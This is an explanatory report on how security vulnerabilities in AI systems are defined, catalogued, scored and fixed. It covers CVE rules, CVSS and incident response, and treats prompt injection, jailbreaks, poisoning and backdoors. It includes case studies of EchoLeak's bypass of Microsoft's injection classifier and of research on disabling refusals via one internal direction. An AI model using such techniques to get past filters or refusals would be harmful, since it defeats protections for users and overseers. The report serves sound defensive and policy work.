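# Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and the duty to respond to incidents

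## How AI systems are built and how software flaws are normally fixed

An AI system is software with a trained model at its centre. Programmers write the instructions for ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from training, an automatic process that fits the model to large amounts of data. Like all software, AI systems have security vulnerabilities. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a manual by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the usual definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a system's explicit or implicit security policy. An explicit policy is a written rule, such as "only the finance team may open the payroll folder". An implicit policy is one that people take for granted, such as the expectation that a stranger's email should not be able to delete files.

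When someone discovers or exploits a vulnerability, the organisations that make and run the system have to respond. They confirm the problem, fix it or work around it, warn others and limit the damage. The software industry has had a shared routine for this since around 2000, and laws on product security and AI now make parts of it a legal duty. The industry developed this routine for ordinary software, so it helps to know what else an AI system contains and who controls each part.

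### The parts of an AI system

An accountancy firm's staff might use an email assistant that summarises incoming messages, drafts replies, looks up appointments and sends mail when an employee approves it. The software company that sells the assistant under its own name buys access to a model from an AI developer, rather than training one, and rents computers from a cloud host to run everything else.

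| Part | What it is in the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model learned to write and to follow instructions | The AI developer |
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves | The AI developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions in plain language, such as "draft replies in a formal tone" | The software company; the accountancy firm may add its own |
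| Filters | Separate programs that check text on its way into or out of the model and block some of it | The AI developer and the software company, each for its own filters |
| Connected tools | Functions for searching the mailbox, reading the calendar and sending mail | The software company builds them; the accountancy firm decides which accounts they can reach |
| Ordinary software | The sign-in page, the database, the code that opens attachments | The software company; the cloud host looks after the machines underneath |

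Each time an employee uses the assistant, ordinary software fetches the message in question and combines it with the system prompt and the employee's request into one stretch of text. A filter checks that text. The model then computes a reply from the text and its weights, a fragment of a word at a time. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, such as a calendar search for Thursday, ordinary software carries out the search and passes the result back to the model as more text. A second filter checks the finished draft before the employee sees it. A model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as write text is an AI agent.

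The rest of this report refers to manufacturers and deployers. A manufacturer is an organisation that develops an AI model or system, or puts it on the market under its own name. The AI developer and the software company are both manufacturers, the first of the model and the second of the assistant. Security guides usually call this party the "vendor", and the EU's AI Act calls it the "provider". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system made by another organisation in its own work or services. Here, the deployer is the accountancy firm. Statutes define these roles in more detail, and sometimes differently.

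CERT/CC uses "deployer" for whoever has to install a repair, and notes that a cloud provider can be both vendor and deployer. The software company is both for the email assistant, because it installs new versions on servers it rents, and the accountants find the new version running the next morning.

Different companies control different parts of an AI product. The software company can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, but only the AI developer can change the weights of a model it rents out. A product built from other companies' components also inherits the flaws in those components. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes this as a familiar problem with third-party code libraries, and a worse one when the buyer cannot inspect the component with the usual tools. Models are often hard to inspect in this way. A product may also depend on a particular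 version of a bought model, which makes updating harder.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose the code that opens attachments in the email assistant has a bug. When it opens a malformed file, it returns another customer's data, so a stranger could read other firms' mail by sending such a file. This is an ordinary software flaw that does not involve the model, and there are established steps for handling it, from discovery to repair.

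A security researcher discovers the flaw, perhaps with an automated testing tool, and has to decide whom to tell. The accepted practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. Immediate publication would help attackers before a repair exists, but customers would remain exposed to the next person who finds the flaw if the researcher told nobody. The process can involve a finder, a reporter (often the same person), the manufacturer, the deployers who need the repair and sometimes a coordinator. The coordinator passes information between the others when many companies share the flaw or when the manufacturer does not answer.

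The manufacturer needs a way to receive the private report. A dedicated email address or web form is enough, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of extracts from the 2017 edition of CERT/CC's guide. Some manufacturers also pay for reports through "bug bounty" programmes, a service that HackerOne sells.

The software company's analysts then triage the report. They try to reproduce what the researcher described, since the report may be mistaken, incomplete or about a problem the company already knows about. If the malformed file does expose another customer's mail, they rank the flaw against the other work waiting for the same engineers.

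A confirmed flaw usually gets an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The identifier lets a researcher, a manufacturer and a customer be sure that they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the catalogue with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and lets other organisations assign identifiers too. As CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains, large software companies generally label flaws in their own products, while CERT/CC labels those that it coordinates. A small manufacturer without that authority can apply to MITRE for an identifier, and so can the researcher if the manufacturer refuses or cannot be found.

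A CVE identifier normally points to particular versions of a particular product, so scanning tools can detect which version a machine is running and look up the flaws on record for it. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that CVE identifiers drive the work of security teams more than vulnerabilities themselves do. Official US rules told agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and in practice people took "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Some real weaknesses never get an identifier. For example, if a customer sets file permissions carelessly, the vulnerability is in that customer's setup, not in the product.

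In 2025, the contract for running the CVE catalogue came close to expiring, which alarmed people across the security field because so much depends on the catalogue. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove that risk.

Alongside the identifier, the flaw receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) guide *Vulnerability Metrics* lists scores in the current versions as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The published figure is normally the base score, which reflects only the flaw's own characteristics. Further metrics can adjust it for attackers' current activity and one organisation's circumstances, but somebody has to work those out separately. A CVSS score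 therefore measures severity, not risk. A critical flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may matter less than a medium one that criminals are using every day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to add its own score to every entry but stopped doing so routinely in April 2026. NIST (2026) reported that submissions of new CVEs had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even after analysing nearly 42,000 in a year, 45% more than in any previous year. They now give priority to the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm. Deployers will therefore rely more on the score that came with the identifier, which for a large company's product may come from the company itself.

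Meanwhile, the engineers write a patch. HackerOne's extracts give the steps in a fixed order: find and isolate the flaw in the code, change the code to eliminate it, test the change, then package and distribute the new version. Patching is a form of remediation, which means removing a vulnerability so that the attack no longer works. Retiring the product is another form. Mitigation means making a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. The software company could mitigate the attachment flaw within the hour by blocking the affected file type, and take a week to finish the patch.

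Once the patch is ready, the company publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Customers are much less likely to install an update if they don't know what it is for, which is a reason to publish an advisory even if the company may prefer to release the patch without comment. The agreed date can change, and evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

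Installation is the last step in the repair, and the flaw remains until it is done. How long installation takes depends on the product. The software company can update the email assistant for every customer at once because the assistant runs on servers that the company controls. If the company had sold a program that customers install themselves, each customer would have to install the update, and some would take months. Certain devices with built-in software can only be repaired by physically replacing them.

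### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

Attackers exploit only some of the vulnerabilities that researchers report. Since 2021, CISA has kept a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of those with evidence of active exploitation. 0dayNews' tracking page *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, a small fraction of all CVEs. Attackers also exploit old flaws. One of seven flaws that CISA added in May 2026 was in Microsoft Windows and had an identifier from 2008.

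US federal agencies must act on the KEV catalogue, and since June 2026 they have followed a directive that sorts flaws by risk. CISA (2026) named four factors: whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* lists the deadlines as three, 14 or 60 days. If the machine is publicly reachable, a flaw in the catalogue has a three-day deadline when attackers can either automate the attack or gain total control through it. A flaw outside the catalogue can have the same deadline if the machine is publicly reachable and attackers can do both. The CVSS score is not one of the four factors. The directive does not bind private companies, but CISA recommends its approach to any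 organisation.

### When an attack happens

A vulnerability is a condition that may exist in a product for years without harming anyone. A cybersecurity incident is an event that compromises, or imminently threatens, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. An incident can occur without a software flaw, for example when a thief logs in with a stolen password. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out how organisations should handle incidents. It is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, a standard American reference.

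The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could deal with most of them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across the whole organisation. Preparation covers governing security risks, identifying them and protecting against them. The response itself consists of detecting an attack, responding to it and recovering from it. Learning runs alongside all of this, and staff should often share lessons immediately rather than after recovery.

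Suppose an attacker exploits the attachment flaw before the patch is ready. A prepared software company has an incident response plan, a written procedure stating who does what before, during and after an incident. The plan names a person with the authority to switch the assistant off. The company detects the attack when its logs show one customer's session retrieving another customer's mail. Its first response is containment, which means stopping an ongoing incident from spreading, for example by cutting off access or shutting down a system. In this case, the company disables attachments. Its staff then work out whose mail the attacker read, remove anything the attacker left behind and tell the affected customers. To recover, they install the patch and turn attachments back on. Afterwards, they might conclude that the logs should have triggered an alarm two days earlier.

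Several organisations share this work. The cloud host may notice the attack first because it can compare activity across many customers. It may also be able to shut down a service faster than the software company. Nelson and colleagues advise specifying these powers in the contract, including whether a provider may deactivate a service on its own initiative.

### What the routine takes for granted

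All of this rests on a few assumptions that hold well enough for most software. To write a patch, an engineer must first isolate the flaw in the code, which assumes that the flaw has a location. In the email assistant, the engineer can trace it to a few lines in the program that opens attachments.

The engineer must also be able to test the repair. She sends the malformed file to both versions of the software and checks that the old one exposes another customer's mail and the new one doesn't. She also opens a few hundred normal attachments to check that nothing else has broken. She then has good grounds to tell customers that the attack no longer works.

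The advisory and the scanning tools depend on version numbers, and therefore on a fixed version replacing the old one. Once every server runs the new release, the flaw is gone from the service. Even with ordinary technology, this replacement doesn't always happen, since many cheap networked devices have no practical way to receive an update.

Finally, the disclosure process makes whoever produces or maintains the product responsible for repairing it, even if that is one volunteer looking after a free code library. If the flaw is in a shared technical standard, and no product can use the standard safely, the CVE rules give the standard a single identifier. As Spring and colleagues point out, this makes it clear that the body behind the standard has to fix the flaw, though every product that uses the standard must then change too. The attachment flaw is a simpler case, because the software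 company wrote the code and is therefore responsible for repairing it.

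## What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI system

The attachment bug in the email assistant is clearly a vulnerability because it lets a stranger read other firms' mail, and an engineer can trace it to a few lines of code. A model's behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and forwards a client's tax return. Yet all the code may be working as its programmers intended.

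CERT/CC's definition still covers this case, because it depends on whether someone can violate a security policy and does not mention code. The accountancy firm has an implicit policy that strangers don't receive clients' files. Spring and colleagues add that the cause may be a software defect, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the environment. A product can therefore become vulnerable without changing. Buildings were not vulnerable to aeroplanes until aeroplanes were invented, and a sticker that makes a model misread a stop sign only became a security problem when cars began to drive themselves.

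The definition is harder to apply when nobody has stated the policy in testable form. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", always makes some mistakes. Spring and colleagues suggest treating its acceptable error rate as the policy, so that an attacker who can force many more errors would be violating it. A single breach violates a policy such as "no outsider may read this file", but an error-rate policy is statistical, and Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts may find such policies difficult to reason about.

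The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give more detailed guidance to numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. The rules combine CERT/CC's wording with a second description, which describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information stays secret, integrity that information and systems stay correct, and availability that they keep working. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

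### The main kinds of attack

Attackers can interfere with a model during its training or once it is in use. Some have a copy of the weights, which they can examine and modify. Others can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. Having the weights makes most attacks easier, but queries alone are often enough. In special cases, researchers have reconstructed a model almost exactly from its outputs.

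| Kind | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it | A wrong answer, such as a filter passing a malicious file as harmless |
| Data poisoning | Someone tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves | Lasting influence over a model that other people will use |
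| Backdoor | A model has hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Control on demand over a model that otherwise seems normal |
| Model extraction | Someone steals the weights or copies the model's behaviour, usually through many queries | A copy of an expensive product, which also helps in planning other attacks |
| Leakage of training data | Queries reveal that a record was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce it | Personal or confidential information |
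| Prompt injection | A model reads text that someone has placed in its way and wrongly follows it as an instruction | Use of whatever the model can reach, such as a victim's mailbox |
| Jailbreak | An input gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse | Forbidden content or assistance |
| Ordinary bug in AI software | The code that trains, loads or runs the model contains a mistake | The same as in any software, up to full control of the machine |

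Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training data, and a backdoor is one possible result. Poisoning can also just make the model perform worse, and someone who can edit the weights can insert a backdoor without touching the training data.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreaker is usually the model's own user, trying to get past the developer's restrictions. In a prompt injection, an outsider takes over a model that is working for someone else. If an accountant asks an email assistant to summarise her inbox and it follows instructions in an attacker's email, she is the victim and has done nothing wrong.

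Some attacks on AI systems barely involve the model. For example, certain file formats for storing weights can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes these attacks to the file format or to the framework, the software that loads and runs the model, because switching to a safe format removes the risk. Bugs like this fit easily into the CVE system. TensorFlow, a widely used framework, has had CVE identifiers for memory-handling mistakes since at least 2018.

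### Would each model need its own CVE identifier?

In 2020, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They considered assigning identifiers to the algorithm that trains a model and to the trained model itself.

Their example of an algorithm was gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors. CERT/CC had already published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs however the attackers choose. The note had CERT/CC's own reference number but no CVE identifier.

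Under the CVE rules, each flaw that someone can fix independently gets its own identifier. For example, programmers can safely handle the known rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, so each program that fails to do so gets its own identifier. But researchers knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rule for unsafe technical standards would have applied, and one identifier would have covered every product that used gradient descent. The rules would have allowed CERT/CC to issue this identifier because it had coordinated the report.

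The identifier would have achieved little in practice. No company or standards body owns gradient descent, so nobody would have been responsible for fixing it. Manufacturers rarely reveal which algorithms they use, so scanning tools could not have found the affected products. Organisations required to fix all "known" vulnerabilities promptly could not have complied.

Several of CERT/CC's analysts therefore thought the problem belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A CVE identifier marks one instance of such a mistake in one product. The rules supported assigning an identifier, but some of the people who apply them disagreed, and the paper left the question open.

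A trained model is more like an ordinary product because it has a maker and a version, and it may stay in use for years. For example, one T-shirt had a printed pattern that hid the wearer from two well-known systems for detecting people in images. A vulnerability identifier for those particular models could have come with useful advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one. Apple may have set a precedent in 2019, when it fixed a listed flaw in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by improving the models behind it.

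But all trained models at the time were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so every new model would have had unresolved vulnerability identifiers on release. It was also unclear whether the many re-implementations of the same design should share an identifier. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred extra identifiers a year, while the programme assigned about 20,000 in 2019. They made that estimate before large language models, and the many adapted copies of them, became widespread.

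NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, objects to vulnerability identifiers for models on other grounds. It argues that if almost any model is open to extraction or adversarial inputs, an identifier for one model only restates a fact about the whole class and gives its users nothing specific to do. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. When an attacker slips a harmful command into a database through a web form, the fault is in the application that passed the command on unchecked. The company makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because people can identify the particular file of weights and stop using it.

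This argument is persuasive for attacks that an application can block with access controls or query limits. It is weaker for prompt injection. Programmers can reliably separate commands from data in a database query, but they have no equally reliable way to do so in an email that a model reads, so an application may follow all the usual advice and still be open to attack.

### How the catalogues treat AI flaws now

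The CVE Program has not set up a separate system for AI. Under its 2026 rules, a numbering authority must not assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards assigning one when the decision is unclear. A product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, may qualify for an identifier.

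Under one rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or implemented wrongly. This weighs against many reports about AI filters. For example, an email slipping past a prompt injection filter would probably not be a vulnerability in itself. But if the email then causes the assistant to reveal a client's file, there is a breach of confidentiality to report.

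According to the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the catalogue, a working group in the programme had drafted a playbook by October 2025 to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should receive identifiers. Like NVIDIA, the group thought that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

A manufacturer that is a numbering authority for its own products usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the manufacturer refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme must judge whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the identifier. Large AI developers now get this first chance. OpenAI (2025) describes itself as a numbering authority for its products and services, and *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability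 Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026.

CWE has gained several entries for AI, including one for adversarial inputs that already existed when Spring and colleagues wrote. PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* describes another for software that fails to check a generative model's output. CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. According to MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), it was first suggested in 2023 and was updated in April 2026.

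Two other references classify attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques, including some aimed at AI agents, and it listed 84 in February according to Last Week in AI (2026). NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Spring and colleagues criticised an early draft for ignoring standard security vocabulary and leaving out failures that arise when an organisation deploys a model. Later editions also cover attacks on generative models, including prompt injection. Neither helps a deployer find out whether a particular product is affected.

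*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. It argues that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code but not problems that emerge from data and model behaviour.

### A broader notion: the flaw

Many complaints about AI systems do not involve an attacker. A recruitment model that ranks equally qualified applicants differently by race harms people even though nobody has breached its security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes the word "flaw" for such problems and defines it as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design.

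Intent is the model's stated purpose, including its main functions, its users and how well it should perform. Scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including its known limitations. The manufacturer would set out both in a model card, a public document that describes the model. For example, the card for a malware detector might state that it flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. A customer who shows that it flags five in a thousand has found a flaw.

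Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one mistake is usually weak evidence of a vulnerability. A single spam message that reaches an inbox might justify a small update to the training data, but an easy way to get any message past the filter is much more serious. Cattell and colleagues accept that some behaviour is so unacceptable that one occurrence is enough to count as a vulnerability, and that somebody has to judge each case.

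"Flaw" is broader than "vulnerability" in that it includes bias and inaccuracy, but it can also be narrower, because the manufacturer writes the card that defines what is in scope. One of the paper's sample statements is "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." Under that statement, a prompt injection is not a flaw, though it may still be a vulnerability if it lets a stranger read a user's mail. To limit the manufacturer's control, Cattell and colleagues propose bringing uses into scope automatically once they become common and having an independent panel hear appeals when a manufacturer rejects a report.

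### Jailbreaks and hallucinations

Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on what the refusal was meant to protect. A user who gets a chatbot to write something it should refuse to write has broken the manufacturer's rules but has not reached anyone's data, altered a system or interrupted a service. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy for CVE identifiers, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the same policy. The jailbreak is a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition if the manufacturer promises in the model card that the model will refuse such requests.

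A way around a refusal does count as a vulnerability when the refusal protects a system. For example, a company might use the system prompt to instruct its customer service chatbot not to reveal one customer's records to another. If a user can get the chatbot to reveal them anyway, confidentiality is breached, and the flaw is a vulnerability by any of the definitions. The company can fix it with ordinary code that gives the chatbot access only to the signed-in customer's records.

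A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If the email assistant invents a meeting, the accountancy firm may lose a client, but nobody has violated a security policy. OpenAI also excludes hallucinations from receiving CVE identifiers. Users should expect an error like one invented meeting, but a hallucination rate well above the rate given in the model card would be a flaw.

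### EchoLeak: a prompt injection with a CVE identifier

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack bypassed several defenses, including a Microsoft classifier meant to catch prompt injections and a safeguard that removes links.

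Microsoft treated the problem as a conventional vulnerability, with an identifier (CVE-2025-32711) and a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the company finished its fix in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerability maliciously. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

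EchoLeak fits the CVE system in most respects. It affected a named product, its owner could change the product, and the attack breached confidentiality. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the official record, lists the affected version only as a dash, so customers could not have used it to check whether their own copies were vulnerable. They had no patch to install in any case. The identifier mainly let people refer to the problem and learn that it had existed.

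Another manufacturer might not have assigned a CVE identifier. OpenAI reserves them mostly for software it distributes, and generally not for problems on its own servers. Two companies could therefore have the same prompt injection vulnerability and fix it equally quickly, yet only one would appear in the catalogue, so counts of CVE identifiers are a poor guide to which AI product is safer.

The identifier also covers only one instance of a common problem. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) reports similar earlier attacks on a dozen products. The risk arises whenever a system can access private data, receive text from an attacker and send information out. Microsoft's fix addressed the reported attack on Copilot, but other assistants with the same three features needed their own fixes.

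### ShadowRay: a vulnerability or a design choice

The company Anyscale maintains Ray, a free framework that spreads AI work across many machines. In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach its control panel over the network could run programs on the machines.

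Anyscale denied that this was a vulnerability. Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, and its documentation told them to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes a statement in which the company called the missing check "a long-standing design decision". The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) has a severity score of 9.8, a note of the company's position, and a "disputed" tag, which means that the programme takes no side.

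Attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability in Ray. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described stolen passwords, database credentials and access keys, and machines that intruders were using to mine cryptocurrency. Some machines had been compromised for at least seven months. Oligo named the vulnerability ShadowRay because many scanning tools ignore disputed vulnerabilities, so security teams did not know that they were exposed. Its evidence included the attackers' own commands in the job histories of compromised machines, although Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. Oligo also has a commercial interest, since it recommends monitoring running systems and sells software that does this.

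Ray had a vulnerability by CERT/CC's definition, because design decisions can cause one and most server owners assume that strangers cannot run programs on their servers. Anyscale bases its case on its explicit policy, which made the network's owner responsible for keeping strangers out. The missing check was not a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition, because it was within the stated intent and did not concern a model's behaviour.

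Under the current CVE rules, authorities should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for settings that are consistently well documented and widely known. That exception is hard to defend in Ray's case. Ray's documentation contained the warning, but the industry experts Oligo Security consulted did not know about the feature, and some ready-made installation files exposed the control panel to the internet by default.

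Anyscale later added an optional check, available from version 2.52.0. PT Security's *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes later campaigns that exploited the vulnerability to build a self-spreading network of hijacked machines, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at over 230,000.

### What severity scores miss

To calculate a CVSS version 3.1 base score, the scorer rates how easy the attack is, based on whether it works remotely, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a victim must do something. The scorer then rates the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and notes whether they spread beyond the vulnerable component. The score should reflect a reasonable worst case.

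Spring and colleagues applied the scoring system to the gradient descent problem. They considered that an attacker might act remotely and automatically, with no account and no help from a victim, and that a worst case could be a self-driving car crash. The problem scored 10.0, the maximum, even with confidentiality left out. The same algorithm also trains models that recommend films, so the score is little help in judging any particular product. They suspected that the score reflected a fault in the scoring system rather than an exceptionally dangerous vulnerability.

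The base score also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. The malformed attachment from the earlier example works every time on an unpatched server, but a prompt injection may work on one attempt in 50, because the model's output varies and depends on the surrounding text. The closest rating in version 3.1 is complexity, which can only be low or high, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts could both be rated high. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a prompt injection vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that could expose the contents of a private discussion. Its scorers rated the complexity as high, which helped keep its score down to 6.4, compared with EchoLeak's 9.3.

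A low success rate may not offer much protection. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an email attack that works 2% of the time, sending 100 emails costs almost nothing and gives an 87% chance of at least one success. With the same success rate, someone who must fool a passing car's camera with a sticker may get only one attempt, and so a 2% chance. A useful assessment would therefore give the success rate, the number of attempts an attacker can make and the model version tested, since an update may raise or lower the rate.

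Some of the researchers who ran the CVE thought experiment had already proposed replacing the single number with a series of questions whose answers depend on who is asking. CISA now uses a version of this method. In March 2024 it added its answers to the ShadowRay record, stating that attackers could automate the attack and that it would give them total control. Under exploitation, CISA recorded only that a proof of concept existed, although according to Oligo, attackers had installed a cryptocurrency miner on a Ray machine on 21 February.

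## Why flaws in trained models are hard to remove

Anyscale eventually added a check to Ray's code that let users close the hole in their servers. Manufacturers can rarely remediate a weakness in a trained model this way. Most of what they do is mitigation, which makes an attack fail more often or limits the damage when it succeeds. They can seldom show that the attack no longer works.

The argument for this view rests on five claims:

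1. Engineers cannot point to the place in the weights where the flaw is.
2. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Tests can show that an attack works, but not that every attack fails.
4. Poisoning and backdoors can survive both inspection and further training.
5. One attack may work on many models, and nobody can recall published weights.

There is good evidence for each claim, but each also has exceptions, and some of the exceptions matter a great deal in practice.

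### Four differences from ordinary software flaws

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) made an early version of the argument in *Securing AI*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They considered how existing disclosure policies would apply to typical machine learning vulnerabilities, and found that these differ from ordinary vulnerabilities in four ways.

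Flaws in trained models are hard to patch. Patches often fix only part of the problem, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. Image classifiers, for example, misread pictures when someone adds a faint pattern of noise to them. In one competition to fix this, the winning model's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and its makers had to train it on over a billion additional images. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. Retraining a large model can also cost more than a manufacturer wants to pay. OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, then its best-known model, but decided that correcting the data and retraining the model was not worth the estimated $4.6 million.

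Second, many systems are inherently vulnerable, meaning that the manufacturer knows about a weakness but cannot or will not fix it. Cost and lost performance are common reasons. Protecting against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence that stops people from altering an image to hide a tank may make it easier to alter an image so that the model detects a tank that isn't there. Lohn and Hoffman compare the users of such systems to organisations that keep running software that its manufacturer no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was in that position in 2017, when the WannaCry attack hit its old Windows XP machines.

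Thirdly, a vulnerability can be specific to one user. A phone's face lock adapts to its owner, so an image that defeats the lock on one phone may not work on another of the same make. When every copy of a model is slightly different, security teams can no longer use version numbers to tell who needs a patch, or rely on digital fingerprints to detect tampering.

The fourth difference is that demonstration attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory, which favours the defender. A pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher might hide it from a recognition system in a test, but the attack fails if the system recognises the launcher in a single frame from an unexpected angle.

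That last point is much less true today. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, mostly about systems that classify images, where an attacker has to deal with lighting, distance and camera angles. An attacker who targets a language model only needs it to read some text, and EchoLeak needed one email. The point about individual users is also partly out of date. Many companies now rent the same few models, so an AI developer can update all of them at once, although each deployer's system prompt, documents and tools still differ. The findings on patches and on inherent vulnerability remain much more accurate.

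### The flaw has no address in the weights

An engineer can trace the email assistant's attachment bug to a few lines of code and change them. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them all together. Any one weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. As Lohn and Hoffman put it, the model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so there is rarely a simple, local mistake to correct.

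Manufacturers correct a model indirectly, by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This changes a great many weights at once. The bad behaviour becomes rarer, but other behaviour may change too, and the right input may still trigger the old behaviour. Researchers have had this problem with "unlearning", a group of methods for removing dangerous or private information from a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists unlearning among many defences that later attacks have regularly broken, along with defences against data poisoning, backdoors and leakage of training data.

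*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is progress towards knowing where a behaviour comes from, but so far it has helped attackers at least as much as defenders, because anyone who holds the weights can use the finding to switch refusals off. A manufacturer who knows where refusal happens still does not know which of the countless possible inputs will fail to trigger it.

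A more important exception is the ordinary code around the model. Engineers patch bugs like those in TensorFlow as they would in any other software. Changing the code can also fix some problems that at first look like model misbehaviour, such as a chatbot revealing other customers' records. The claim about location therefore applies only to the weights, and a manufacturer should look for a fault in the code before concluding that a problem has no fix.

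### Instructions and data arrive as the same text

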